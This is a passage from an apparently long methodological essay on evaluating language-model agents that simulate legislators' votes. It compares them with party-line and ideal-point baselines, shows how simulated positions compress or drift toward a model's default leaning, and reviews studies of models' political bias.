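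The 100 votes are weak evidence that the agent is less accurate overall than the baseline. The two methods disagree only on the 12 votes where the agent predicted a dissent. The baseline is right on 8 of these and the agent on 4, and a fair coin would split 12 flips at least that unevenly 39 percent of the time. The 100 votes are fairly strong evidence, however, that the agent can spot likely dissents.

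A proxy that has to vote without consulting Reyes should follow the party every time, because even where the agent predicts a dissent, he is loyal two times out of three. If it can consult him, it should ask about the 12 votes where the agent predicts a dissent and follow the party on the rest, which gets 96 of 100 right. Asking about 12 votes chosen at random would get about 93 right. The proxy therefore needs the agent with the lower accuracy to identify which votes to ask about. Schneier and Sanders imagined this kind of proxy, one that consults its owner only when it is unsure.

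A probability score shows the difference. Suppose the tester found the same pattern in earlier votes and therefore gives Reyes a 33 percent chance of dissent on votes where the agent predicts dissent, and a 5 percent chance on the rest. The Brier score is then 0.065, compared with 0.074 for a baseline that gives him an 8 percent chance of dissent on every vote. The gap is small because most of his votes are easy to predict with either method.

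The agent's recall of 50 percent is based on only eight dissents, so it has a standard error of about 18 points, and the real rate could easily be 30 or 70 percent. A tester has to pool dissents from many members, and some members add very few. Roll Call found that Bernie Sanders voted against the Democrats on just two unity votes in 2025, which is too few to tell whether an agent understood his reasons.

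Simulated members can dissent as often as real ones but on different votes, so comparing dissent rates is not enough. Kreutner and colleagues report that their simulated members left the group line about as often as the real ones did. An agent that predicted 8 dissents for Reyes, all on the wrong bills, would match Reyes's rate exactly but score 84.

### A digital twin of Congress

The tweet-based system of Helm and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It used Llama 3 8B, a small model released in 2024, and predicted each member's vote from the votes of other members whose generated tweets were most similar. Its median accuracy across 13 bills was 87 percent, which is well above the 62 percent from guessing the majority position on each bill but just below the 88 percent from the party-line baseline.

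Nearly all the votes took place after the model's training data ended in March 2023, so that data could not have included their results. But the test held out some members' votes on each bill rather than whole bills. Helm and colleagues divided the members who had voted into ten groups and predicted each group's votes from the votes of the other nine. The system therefore already had most of the votes on a bill and only had to predict which side the remaining members took.

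The party-line baseline also used the other members' votes on the bill, so comparing 87 with 88 is fair in that respect. But the comparison slightly favours the tweets, because the system can consult 1, 5, 9, 19 or 49 neighbours, and Helm and colleagues reported the result for whichever number did best on each bill. They acknowledge that this usually biases accuracy upwards. The party-line baseline has no such setting.

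Helm and colleagues report a harder test in an endnote. For four bills that went on to recorded votes in the Senate, they trained the system on the House votes and predicted how senators would vote. It got 94, 73, 74 and 70 percent right. Assuming that senators would follow the majority of their party in the House got 100, 82, 69 and 65 percent. The tweet-based system did better on the two bills where the party line was weakest and worse on the other two, averaging about a point lower. Helm and colleagues argue that their method is better when predicting along party lines isn't accurate. The last two bills give that some support, but the second goes against it, because nearly a fifth of senators broke with the House party line and the system still did worse.

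For dissent they built a separate measure, the flip score. The system finds the House member of the senator's own party who voted against that party and whose generated tweets are most like the senator's. The score is 1 divided by the distance between the two:

flip score = 1 / (distance to the nearest dissenter in the same party)

The score is 0.5 at a distance of 2 and 0.25 at a distance of 4. A senator whose party had no dissenters in the House scores 0. Helm and colleagues then sorted the other scores on each bill into five equal bands and counted how many senators in each band crossed party lines. A line fitted to the results rises from about 10 percent of senators in the bottom band to 32 percent in the top band.

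This result is more interesting than the 87 percent because it concerns the votes that a party label gets wrong. It is also easy to read too much into it, since the line rests on six points from four bills. A party with many dissenters in the House gives each senator more chances of a close match, so a high score may partly reflect the party's division over the bill rather than anything specific to the senator. Comparing only senators of the same party on the same bill would separate the two explanations. The difference matters to anyone claiming to have built a twin of a particular senator, though it might not matter to a lobbyist deciding whom to call.

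### EuroParlVote

*Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) introduced EuroParlVote, which links about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament to the speakers' votes. A model reads the topic of the debate and a member's speech, then predicts how that member voted. The test set has 774 votes for and 774 against, so always answering "for" scores 50 percent. The training set keeps the natural proportions, with 88 percent of votes in favor.

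Yang and colleagues give two useful baselines. Predicting that members will vote the way their political group most often did in the training data is right 65.3 percent of the time and requires no information about the proposal. Predicting that they will vote with their group's majority on the particular vote is right 88.3 percent of the time, but it depends on how the group voted, which nobody knows in advance.

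The five models fell between the two, apart from a little overlap at the bottom. Without being told the speaker's gender or group, GPT-4o got 84.2 percent right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku 80.6, Mistral Large 75.4 and Llama 3.2 3B 67.1. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The results varied a good deal by political group, and so did the effect of adding a sentence that named the group:

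| Political group | GPT-4o: without, with label | Gemini 2.5 Flash: without, with label | Llama 3.2 3B: without, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 75.2, 77.4 | 68.4, 68.4 | 47.4, 49.0 |
| Greens (left) | 66.2, 67.6 | 64.8, 71.7 | 61.4, 63.5 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 88.1, 87.7 | 76.2, 75.3 | 88.9, 87.7 |
| Renew (liberal) | 88.5, 89.9 | 80.6, 85.6 | 86.3, 85.6 |
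| European People's Party (centre-right) | 83.0, 82.7 | 79.6, 83.0 | 81.3, 81.0 |
| Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 83.8, 86.9 | 76.1, 86.9 | 53.6, 50.5 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 86.1, 88.6 | 80.4, 85.0 | 60.0, 63.2 |

The label helped most where the models had been weakest, though not reliably. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the Conservatives and Reformists by nearly 11 points but lowered Llama's by 3. Any such gain comes from knowledge about groups, so it doesn't make the simulation more like one conservative than another.

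The bigger limitation is that a member who has just told the chamber what is wrong with a proposal has usually revealed their vote. When Yang and colleagues removed the speeches and left only the topic and the speaker's gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50.4 percent because it answered "for" almost every time. GPT-4o evidently wasn't recalling the results from the topics, so the 84 percent measures how well it can tell a speaker's position from a speech. Its mistakes fit this interpretation. It took criticism of slow implementation for opposition, although the speaker went on to support the measure, and it missed the sarcasm in a remark that the European Commission never makes mistakes.

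A proxy needs to read speeches correctly when the person it represents has spoken on the subject, but a citizen with a long ballot has rarely made a speech about each proposition. Kreutner and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model read anonymised speeches by representatives of all the groups and had to predict which of them the member would side with. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, predicted a group's majority position correctly 86 percent of the time. For the centre-left, liberal and Green groups, most of the remaining errors came from members who voted against their group. For groups at the edges, the model often got the group's position wrong. Reporting these two kinds of error separately is more informative than a single score, because only the errors from members who voted against their group are about individuals.

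EuroParlVote also includes a check that other tests could use. Yang and colleagues changed the speakers' stated gender and left the speeches alone, a change that should make no difference to the vote. Mistral Large got 77.8 percent right when they labelled every speaker a man and 70.6 percent when they labelled every speaker a woman, while GPT-4o's accuracy barely moved. Mistral Large's 7-point difference is about half the gap between its accuracy and the within-group figure of 88.3 percent.

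The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Llama's average was 4.0 and GPT-4o's was 3.9, although Llama made twice as many errors. A proxy that used ratings like Llama's to decide when to consult its owner would probably do so too rarely. Probabilities checked against held-out votes would be a safer basis for that decision.

### Which baselines an agent has to beat

Yang and colleagues call the 88.3 percent a soft upper bound, which is accurate for a model that uses only group information. But the figure is the party-line baseline, so a model meant to represent individuals should exceed it by predicting at least some of the dissents. No model in the study exceeded it overall.

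The comparison is unfair to an agent forecasting a new bill, because the party-line baseline uses the party's actual vote while the agent has to predict it. An agent could model Marsh very well and still score lower because it misjudged her party. The tester can correct for this by telling the agent how each party's majority voted and asking only whether Marsh voted with hers. If the agent still can't beat the party line, the test gives no evidence that it captures anything about her beyond her party. Without a party-line score for comparison, even the Political Actor Agent's accuracy of 92 percent doesn't show whether it predicts legislators' votes better than party alone would.

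Conventional methods also struggle to predict votes better than the party line does. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (2025) applied several of them to votes in different countries. The best result was 85.2 percent, for Israel. In the United States, the model had trouble separating Republican votes for and against bills, especially when members departed from the party line. In Canada, it failed to predict the votes of two Conservatives who broke with their party to support museum funding. Such failures are common, and a language model that shares them does not improve on conventional methods for the votes where improvement is most needed.

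Beating the party line still wouldn't show that the agent has learned much about Marsh in particular. She is a moderate, and moderates dissent most on bills whose cut-points fall inside their own party. An ideal-point model that estimates β and α from the bill's text, as Gerrish and Blei's does, can predict some of those dissents from her ideal point alone. So the second baseline is a model of this kind, given the same earlier votes and bill information as the agent. That information should include the sponsors' parties if the agent's prompt names the sponsors, since *Party Matters* found that they improve predictions so much. An agent that beats the party line but only ties with this model has learned where Marsh stands on the left-right scale. To beat the model, it must have learned something more specific, perhaps that she breaks with her party on farm subsidies but never on taxes.

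The third baseline predicts that Marsh will vote on each of the last 200 roll calls as one colleague does, the member who agreed with her most often on her first 800. If they agreed on 770 of the 800 and the pattern holds, this baseline will be right about 192 times, compared with the agent's 186. Like the party-line baseline, it uses votes that nobody has before the roll call, so a forecasting tool can be useful without beating it. But a simulation that claims to represent Marsh herself should beat it, because otherwise another Republican's votes match hers better than the simulation does.

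The tester has to choose the colleague using only the first 800 votes. Picking whoever matches best on the last 200 would repeat the bias in Helm and colleagues' choice of neighbours. Another useful test is to give the agent the colleague's vote on each bill and ask where Marsh would differ. If the two members agreed on 192 of the last 200 votes, they would differ on only eight, so a convincing answer needs many pairs of similar members. But party and general ideology can help very little in predicting these differences, so an agent that gets them right must be using other information about Marsh.

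## Comparing the simulated person's position with the real one

An agent that gets 186 of Ellen Marsh's 200 held-out votes right still makes 14 errors, which may place the simulated Marsh to the left or right of the real one. To find out, a tester estimates an ideal point from the agent's 200 answers.

### Solving for the simulated position

The bills are real, so the real chamber's votes already supply their parameters, β and α, and the tester keeps these fixed. The only unknown is the simulated member's position, x. The best estimate is the value that makes the agent's votes most probable under the formula P(yea) = F(βx − α). With the logistic curve, that value satisfies one equation:

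sum of β × v = sum of β × F(βx − α)

Both sums run over all the bills, and v is 1 for a yea and 0 for a nay. The left side adds up β for every bill the agent supported. The right side is the total the formula predicts for a member at x, so the tester adjusts x until the two sides match.

Suppose 100 conservative bills all have a cut-point of 0.5. Fifty have β = 2 and α = 1, and the other fifty divide the chamber more sharply, with β = 6 and α = 3. Marsh votes yea on 32 of the first fifty and 43 of the second. The left side of the equation is 2 × 32 + 6 × 43 = 322, and the right side equals 322 when x is 0.8.

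One agent copies Marsh's record but adds four yeas on the first fifty bills. This raises the total to 330 and puts the simulated Marsh at 0.83. Another agent adds four yeas on the sharper bills instead, which raises the total to 346 and puts her at 0.91. Both agents match her real vote 96 times out of 100, but the second agent's error in her position is more than three times as large.

Political scientists already use this procedure on real members. Voteview's *One Congress at a Time DW-NOMINATE (Nokken-Poole)* describes how Timothy Nokken and Keith Poole studied members who changed party. They estimated the positions of each roll call's yea and nay outcomes, assuming that members keep one position for their whole career. Then they held those outcomes fixed and estimated a new position for each member in each Congress. A tester does the same with simulated votes in place of the member's votes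 in a later Congress.

The real Marsh's position needs to be estimated from the same 200 bills as the simulated one's, because the choice of votes can change a member's estimated position. Kisaalita (2020), in *Pick Your Poison*, studied the votes that interest groups select for rating legislators. Using a small set of votes didn't necessarily give inconsistent positions, but certain kinds of votes changed the positions substantially.

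Some gap between the two positions is due to chance. In the 100-bill example, the standard error is about 0.06, so the first agent's gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. For real members' DW-NOMINATE scores, Carroll, Lewis, Lo and colleagues (2009) report standard errors of 1 to 4 percent of the scale's range. Testers can also check the procedure on artificial votes before any agent takes part. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) did this with 395 legislators and 1,455 bills from the 112th Congress, generating votes from known positions and recovering those positions well. The standard errors were larger toward the ends of the scale and for members with many missing votes.

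### Best guesses and random answers

An agent could know exactly how likely Marsh is to vote yea on each bill and still misplace her. At her position of 0.8, that probability is 0.65 on the milder bills and 0.86 on the sharper ones. If the agent always gives her more likely vote, it votes yea on all 100 bills. The fit to that record keeps improving as x moves right, so no position fits best. The problem is smaller when some bills have cut-points to Marsh's right, because her more likely vote on those is nay.

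Asking the agent for probabilities avoids this. If it answers 0.65 and 0.86 and the tester puts these into the equation in place of v, the simulated Marsh's position comes out at 0.8. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a similar idea, treating a model's answer probabilities as those of one imaginary pupil and comparing them with curves estimated from real pupils. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a chosen answer and a probability are different kinds of observation, so a tester should report which of them produced a position.

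Random answers have the opposite effect and make members look moderate. For example, if 100 bills have β = 2 and a cut-point of 0, a member at 2 votes yea on 98 percent of them. Suppose the agent matches this voting pattern, except that 30 percent of its answers depend only on whether the prompt lists yea or nay first. If the tester alternates the order, those answers split evenly, and the agent votes yea on 84 percent of the bills. Its fitted position is then 0.82 instead of 2. Likewise, a member at −2 would be placed at −0.82.

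An agent that tossed a coin on every bill would look like a centrist. If half the bills have a cut-point of −1 and half have a cut-point of 1, the agent's fitted position would be about 0. When β is 6, a real member at 0 would support nearly all of the first group and oppose nearly all of the second, but the agent would support about half of each. The tester should therefore also report what share of simulated votes match the side predicted by the fitted position. For real members of recent Congresses, Carroll and colleagues (2015) put that share at 90 percent or more.

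### Why the scales have to match

Four members have real positions of −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. With the bill parameters fixed, their simulated positions are −0.26, −0.18, −0.02 and 0.06. These are much closer together, and the most conservative member is barely right of centre.

A tester who ran a scaling program on the simulated votes alone could miss these errors. Such a program needs anchors, so the tester might fix the outer two members at −0.8 and 0.8, much as Clinton and colleagues fixed Kennedy and Helms. The other two would then come out at −0.4 and 0.4, and all four simulated positions would equal the real ones. Rescaling both sets of positions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would hide the errors in the same way.

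The errors have moved into the bill parameters. For example, to explain the simulated votes with the members back at their real positions, the program has to reduce one bill's β from 6 to 1.2 and move its cut-point from 0.5 to 3, far to the right of every member. A tester who looked only at the members would miss this. In a related problem with simulated exams, the range of estimated question difficulties shrinks when simulated examinees differ too little from one another, according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026). The form of the distortion depends on how the program anchors its scale.

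The tester can still compare two separate scales by stretching and shifting the simulated one until its bills lie as close as possible to the same bills on the real scale. Aligning the scales by their members instead would remove the errors the test is meant to detect.

A third option is to scale the real and simulated records together. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had models from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.4 vote on 1,221 bills as an unnamed member of the House. They then placed 42 models and 1,327 real members on one W-NOMINATE map. Adding so few simulated records can hardly change the map. But if a tester simulated every member of the House, half the records would be simulated, and they would influence the bill parameters as much as the real ones.

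Joint scaling also assumes that a bill has the same parameters for both groups. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013) show that this assumption fails statistical tests when the groups are legislators and their constituents, and *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites* warns that the standard joint method can produce misleading results. Keeping the real parameters fixed prevents the simulated votes from changing the scale, but it still assumes that β and α describe how the agents respond to a bill. The tester can check this assumption for each bill. If agents support farm subsidies much more often than real members at the same positions do, the real parameters for farm bills don't fit the agents, and a single position can't represent the difference.

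### Slope, shift and order within parties

In the four-member example, the correlation between real and simulated positions is exactly 1. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and it doesn't depend on how steep the line is or where it lies. A strong correlation between legislators' positions and their constituents' therefore doesn't show that the two are close together. Lewis and Tausanovitch trace this objection to Christopher Achen, who made it in 1978 against a 1963 study of Congress by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes.

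The line itself is more informative:

simulated = a + b × real

Here the slope, b, is 0.2 and the shift, a, is −0.1. For the member at 0.8, the line gives −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.06. A faithful simulation would have a slope of 1 and a shift of 0. A slope of 0.2 means a real gap of 1 between two members shrinks to 0.2 in the simulation. Variance depends on squared distances, so the simulated positions have 4 percent of the real variance (0.2² = 0.04). When the points don't lie exactly on the line, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the real one. The slope alone then doesn't determine the variance, so the tester should report both.

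The slope can also exceed 1. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini detailed descriptions of partisans and asked whether they would follow a member of the other party on social media. Among real users, 33 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans did so, but the simulated partisans were much less willing. When the researchers removed all the political details, the simulated figures rose to 46.0 and 22.4 percent, so the fuller description had exaggerated the difference between the parties.

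The shift's value depends on where the scale puts zero, so the average gap between simulated and real positions is easier to interpret. In the four-member example, both are −0.1. A shift can also come from a tendency to vote yea rather than a political leaning. Kreutner and colleagues found that their Llama models consistently predicted too many votes in favour. For example, suppose a member at 0 votes on 80 conservative bills and 20 liberal ones, with β at 2 and −2 respectively and every cut-point at 0. The member supports half of each group. An agent that turns half of the member's nays into yeas supports 60 of the conservative bills and 15 of the liberal ones. Its fitted position is 0.31, but it would be −0.31 if there were 80 liberal bills and 20 conservative ones.

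Slope and shift can both look good in a simulation that knows nothing beyond party. In this invented chamber, one simulation gives every member their party's average position, and another gets the order within each party exactly backwards:

| | Real position | Party average | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Democrat | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Second Democrat | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Third Democrat | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
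| First Republican | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second Republican | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third Republican | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with real positions | | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Slope, all members | | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Slope within each party | | 0 | −0.5 |

The shift is 0 in both cases. The problem is visible only in the figures within each party, so a tester should always report those separately. Wu and colleagues' results for ChatGPT showed a milder version of this problem, since the correlation was much weaker among Republicans than across the whole Senate. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023), which asked GPT-3.5 for senators' positions directly, also compared them with established scores across and within parties.

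Some published measures can't detect when a simulation gives everyone in a group the group's average score. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) conditioned models on ideological positions and compared their scores with those of real members of Congress. It counted a score as well aligned if it lay within one standard deviation of the average for members with that position, so a simulation that always gave the average would pass. The study also found that fine-tuned models separated centrists from extremists better but blurred neighbouring positions.

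Compression may mean that the agent has too little information. If it is told only that someone is a Republican, the party average is its best estimate. To recognise this case, the tester can reverse the regression and predict real positions from simulated ones. For the party averages in the table, the slope is then 1, so the simulated positions are right on average but lack detail. For the four members at the start, the slope is 5. That simulation had enough information to order the members and space them in the right proportions, but it still placed them five times too close together.

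### Compression among citizens in three countries

The most detailed evidence on compression comes from a study of ordinary people. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, who had each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals on online platforms. Open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, all with at most 32 billion parameters, then made the same choices on each person's behalf.

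The prompts gave the models only each person's age, sex and self-placement on a numerical left-right scale. In Chile, 87 percent of participants had the same profile as at least one other participant. The prompts contained no past choices, so the task was much harder than predicting Marsh's votes from 20 or 800 earlier ones.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed the participants and the proposals on a two-dimensional map, using a neural network trained on the choices. They made separate maps from the human and the simulated choices, then aligned the maps by the proposals. In their main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4 to 6.2 percent of the variance of the real people's positions in Chile, 2.5 to 4.3 percent in Brazil and 8.6 to 10.5 percent in France. Making the models' answers more random hardly reduced the difference.

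The exact percentages are less certain than the finding that simulated variance is lower than human variance. The main figures come from one starting point of the neural network. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia repeated nine of the comparisons from 30 starting points each, the simulated variance was below the human value all 270 times, but the averages ranged from about 4 to 21 percent.

The alignment may also cause some of the compression. It rescales the simulated map to bring the simulated proposals as close as possible to the human ones, and when the two maps match badly, the best-fitting scale is small. In one dimension, if the two sets of proposals have the same spread but correlate at only 0.3, that scale is 0.3. Applying it to the simulated people cuts their variance to 9 percent of the original, even if they were as varied as real people. The maps did match badly, with a correlation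 between human and simulated distances among proposals of at most 0.14 across the main Chilean comparisons and between 0.24 and 0.31 in France, where the models also kept the most variance. Fixing the proposals at their human positions and solving for each simulated person's position, as with Marsh and her bills, would avoid this step.

Sparse profiles are another likely cause, as Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge. They also found that swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3 and 31.2 percent of the models' choices, which is about as much arbitrariness as in the earlier example where a member at 2 ended up at 0.82.

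The models also did worse than very simple methods. On the last two choices of each Chilean participant, these were the results:

| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 percent |
| Language models | 53.0 to 61.4 percent |
| Map fitted to the human choices | 66.2 percent |
| The more popular proposal | 67.9 percent |
| Personal characteristics and the proposals | 68.7 percent |

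The popularity method predicts the same choice for everybody. It had an advantage because it learned from the participants' first 18 choices, while the models saw none of them. Still, anyone with such data would predict a person's choices better with the popularity method than by asking these models to simulate that person.

Telling the models where a person stood politically lowered their agreement with the person's real choices by 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points in all six Chilean comparisons, but it made the simulated people's politics much easier to recognise. A classifier using Qwen3-32B's choices and some personal characteristics could tell left from right 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent when it used the real people's choices.

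Part of the problem was that the Chilean prompt gave a number out of 10 without explaining which end was left. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends as extreme left and extreme right, 28.1 percent of Qwen3-32B's choices changed. The labels corrected the direction of the simulated left-right divide, raising its correlation with the real divide across proposals from −0.44 to 0.41. But they also worsened the compression, reducing the simulated variance from 6.2 to 1.6 percent of the human value.

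These results show that a simulation can reproduce a recognisable left and right while losing most of the differences between people. They don't measure compression among simulated legislators, because the participants were volunteers choosing between two policies, with no party leaders and no yes-or-no votes, and the models had no record of the volunteers' earlier behaviour.

### Ideological types in Chile's Constitutional Convention

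In *Building an Archetype*, Chumacero (2026) tested simulated votes against those of Chile's Constitutional Convention, which in 2021 and 2022 drafted a new constitution that voters later rejected. The convention's 154 active members took 4,609 roll-call votes. In June 2026, Chumacero had five models vote on the proposals: ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, Grok 4 and Microsoft Copilot, which didn't display its version.

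The models voted as eight ideological archetypes, including a communist, a social democrat, a conservative and a libertarian, rather than as particular members. They received a short definition of each archetype and the text of each proposal, but no information about the members. Chumacero calculated how often each real member agreed with each archetype, and compared this with the member's left-right position from W-NOMINATE and the Bayesian model.

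Convention members further to the right agreed less with the left-wing archetypes, with correlations of about −0.9. Chumacero found even stronger correlations using a method that involves no language model and doesn't read the proposals. Agreement with the most left-wing member of the Convention correlated with position at −0.968, and agreement with the most right-wing member at 0.962.

The same method works in the small chamber of Avila, Brandt, Cole and Dunn. Avila is at one end, and counting how often each member agrees with Avila puts everybody in the right order. Any consistent voter at one end of a chamber can be used this way, so a crude caricature of a conservative could pass a test of whether the simulated person ranks the real members correctly.

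The results were worse for the right-wing archetypes. The correlation for the conservative should have been positive, and it was with ChatGPT (0.857) and Claude (0.513). With Grok it was −0.588, so the members who voted most like Grok's simulated conservative tended to be on the left.

Such a reversal can happen when a model has every archetype support most proposals. Suppose that all the archetypes support 70 of 100 proposals, and that they divide on the other 30, which the simulated conservative opposes. A left-wing member who supports all 100 agrees with the conservative 70 times. A right-wing member who opposes 60 of the 70 and all of the 30 agrees only 40 times. If only the 30 proposals that divide the archetypes are counted, the right-wing member agrees 30 times and the left-wing member never does.

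To fix this, Chumacero kept only votes with at least two archetypes on each side. This left 1,195 of the 2,612 proposals that Grok had classified, and Grok's correlation for the conservative archetype rose from −0.588 to 0.868. Claude's rose from 0.513 to 0.878. The correlations for all five models now had the expected sign for all eight archetypes, without any change to the prompts or the simulated votes.

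The archetypes also agreed with political groups that were not used to create them. A randomly chosen member of the right-wing UDI party agreed with the simulated conservative more than a randomly chosen non-member did in over 99 percent of comparisons. Members of Chile Digno, a coalition made up mainly of the Communist Party, agreed with the simulated communist more than non-members did in 76 to 80 percent of such comparisons.

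The models were much worse at telling similar archetypes apart. On the informative votes, Claude's communist, socialist and social democrat all had a correlation of −0.936, and its conservative and libertarian both had 0.878. Copilot, Gemini and Grok produced similar ties. The definitions describe a communist who wants central planning and a social democrat who wants a market economy, so near-identical results suggest that these four models were mostly simulating two sides. The table of party averages shows the same loss of differences within a side. Chumacero instead counts the similarity between related archetypes as a sign of coherence.

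### Choosing informative votes

Fixing the bill parameters already does part of what Chumacero did by hand. The fitting equation multiplies each vote by β, so a consensus bill with β near 0 has almost no effect on the simulated position. But a large β isn't enough, because the cut-point also has to be near the member. The information that a vote gives about a member at x is

β² × P × (1 − P)

where P is that member's probability of voting yea. The standard error of the position is 1 divided by the square root of the total over all bills. For Marsh at 0.8, a bill with β = 6 and a cut-point of 0.8 contributes 36 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9. With the cut-point at 0, where the bill would separate the parties, it contributes only 0.29. One vote that divides Republicans near Marsh is therefore worth about 31 votes that divide Republicans from Democrats.

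To measure the order of members within a party, a tester needs enough votes of this kind, but party leaders tend to keep them off the floor. The tester should choose the votes before seeing the agents' answers, using parameters estimated from the real chamber without the members under test. A tester who chose after seeing the answers could easily keep the bills on which the simulation happened to look good. Kisaalita found that interest groups' choices of votes reflected their own political motives.

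The agent also has to know what the bill does. In the Convention, some votes concerned numbered amendments whose content the minutes didn't describe. These votes can divide members sharply and be useful for estimating their real positions, but an agent can only guess how to vote on them. The five models classified between 2,252 and 2,612 of the 4,609 votes as having enough substance to use. Using fewer votes need not change the real positions much. When Chumacero re-estimated them from 1,452 votes that a human expert had judged likely to divide left from right, the members' order correlated at 0.975 with their order from the full record. That result is for the Convention as a whole, so the tester still has to check that the remaining votes separate members of the same party.

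## Drift toward the model's default position

One simulation placed four members with real positions from −0.8 to 0.8 between −0.26 and 0.06, close together and slightly left of centre. The model may have known too little about the members to tell them apart, or it may have drifted toward its default position. To distinguish these, a tester has to separately measure the model's position when it represents nobody. If that position is about the same, drift is the more likely explanation.

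### How to measure a default position

To find a model's default position, a tester asks it to vote on a set of bills without describing a voter, then places its votes among those of real parties or legislators. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They used PoliBias, a January 2026 collection of 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. They gave each model only the clauses that propose action, because the preambles often try to persuade, and told it to answer "for" or "against". It could also abstain on the Spanish motions.

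Chen and colleagues turned these answers into positions using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate Europe's parties on an economic scale from left to right and a cultural scale from liberal to traditional. They used partial least squares regression to find the combinations of votes that best predicted the parties' ratings, then applied the same weights to each model's votes. To check the method, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. These predictions accounted for 81 to 97 percent of the variation in the ratings.

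The models mostly landed on the centre-left. In Norway they were close to Labour and the parties to its left. In the Netherlands they matched the progressive parties on economics but scored about 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, where those parties score 1 to 2, which put them closer to the Christian Democrats on culture. In Spain they were somewhat further right on economics and were closest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, one left-wing and one centrist. In all three countries the models agreed least with parties on the right.

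These results come from old and mostly small models. The newest commercial one was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and most of the others were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Such models may score near the middle of a scale because their answers are erratic. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by giving the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. Across such combinations, guessing at random or always choosing the first option averages out to the exact centre, so a model can score in the centre without being centrist. Always agreeing, however, moves the score toward an edge.

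The default also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues attributed the same motion to different parties, most models supported it less often if it supposedly came from the right. The default can also change over time. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried 12 models almost daily for four months and found both gradual and sudden changes in the answers, some of which matched no announced update. A tester should therefore measure the default at the same time as the simulation, on the same bills and in the same format. If the agent playing Ellen Marsh gives reasons before it votes, the model should also give reasons when it votes without a persona, as models did when Fulay and colleagues measured defaults.

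### Do newer models still lean left?

For Congress, the best evidence on newer models comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who included GPT-5.4 and other models from 2026. On the main dimension of their map of House votes, the models were spread out between the two parties, with GPT-5.4 among the most conservative. But when the same models answered survey questions as an American voter, all of them were on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in the House votes and among the most liberal in the survey.

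The lean also varied by issue. A large majority of models were to the left of the average strong Democrat on health care, government spending, climate and welfare, but most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on guns, immigration and taxes. A model might therefore pull Marsh to the left on health bills and hardly at all on gun bills. Describing the model as having a single default position would hide this difference.

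Much of the lean seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three older open models before and after this training. The earlier versions were mostly near the political centre, and the finished ones were close to strong Democrats.

Models may lean less to the left when they vote on concrete proposals. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave eight flagship models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a Swiss election questionnaire and the official summaries of 48 real referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centre party, on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

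Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has costs. Memorization might also explain the result. Barmettler argues that memorizing a referendum's outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that voted according to memorized outcomes would agree most with the parties that are usually on the winning side, and GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. The models matched outcomes about as often in referendums held after their release, which is evidence against memorization, but there were few such referendums.

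*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models with eight parties in Sweden's 2026 election and found that the Social Democrats were nearest to every model. But they were still about 1.5 points away on a scale 4 points wide, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. A tester therefore can't assume that a model drifting toward its default position is moving left.

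### A formula for drift

Suppose each simulated position is a mixture of the member's real position and the model's default:

simulated = (1 − λ) × real + λ × default

The weight λ is 0 if the default has no influence and 1 if every simulated member votes exactly as the model does by default. Matching this to the fitted line, simulated = a + b × real, gives b = 1 − λ and a = λ × default. The line therefore implies a default of its own, which we can call the point of attraction:

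point of attraction = a / (1 − b)

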